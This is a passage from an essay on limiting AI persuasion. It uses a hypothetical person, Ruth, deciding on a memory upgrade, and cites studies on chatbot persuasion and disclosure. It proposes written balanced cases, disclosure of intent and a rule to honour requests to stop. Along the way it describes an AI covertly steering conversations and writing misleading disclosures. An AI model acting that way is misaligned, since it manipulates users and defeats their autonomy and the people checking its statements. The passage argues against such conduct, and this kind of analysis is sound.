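Balance doesn't limit the number of arguments, and a great many on both sides may be no easier to weigh than a great many on one. The system could write both cases down, at a length Ruth chooses, and let her read them alone. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a conversation with one model was 41% more persuasive than a written message from the same model. Writing would therefore be less persuasive, which is an advantage here.

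**The system would disclose its prediction.** It would tell Ruth that it expects her idealized self to accept, how it idealized her, and whether it is now trying to change her mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested something similar with 1,500 British adults, who talked to a chatbot promoting a policy. With no disclosure, the chatbot moved them 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label identifying it as AI made no real difference (13.1 points), but when people also saw its instructions and the position it would argue for, the shift fell to 6.3. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people in which even a general warning about persuasion by chatbots gave some protection.

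Half of the effect survived full disclosure, so a warning alone wouldn't protect Ruth from a much better persuader. Disclosure may also make people more suspicious of good arguments, including the true one about her memories. The prediction "A wiser version of you would say yes" also pressures her to defer without understanding why, so the system should have to add that the wiser version has extra neurons and perhaps different desires. Somebody else would need to check these statements, because the system could write a misleading disclosure.

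**The system should honor a request to stop.** This rule respects Ruth's will most directly, and it is the easiest to evade. If she says she doesn't want to discuss the upgrade again, the system shouldn't raise it through her sister or steer a conversation about gardening toward the pleasures of a better memory. Covert argument had little effect in the eight-week experiment, but that chatbot had to wait for the topic to come up. Ruth could reopen the discussion whenever she liked, and the system shouldn't take her silence as a sign that she is wavering.

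The case is harder if Ruth asks the system to stop before it has told her about her memories. It could reply that it knows one fact about the procedure that bears on a reason she has given, and ask whether she wants to hear it. If she says no, it should stop, even though she will go on refusing partly because of a mistake that one sentence could have corrected.
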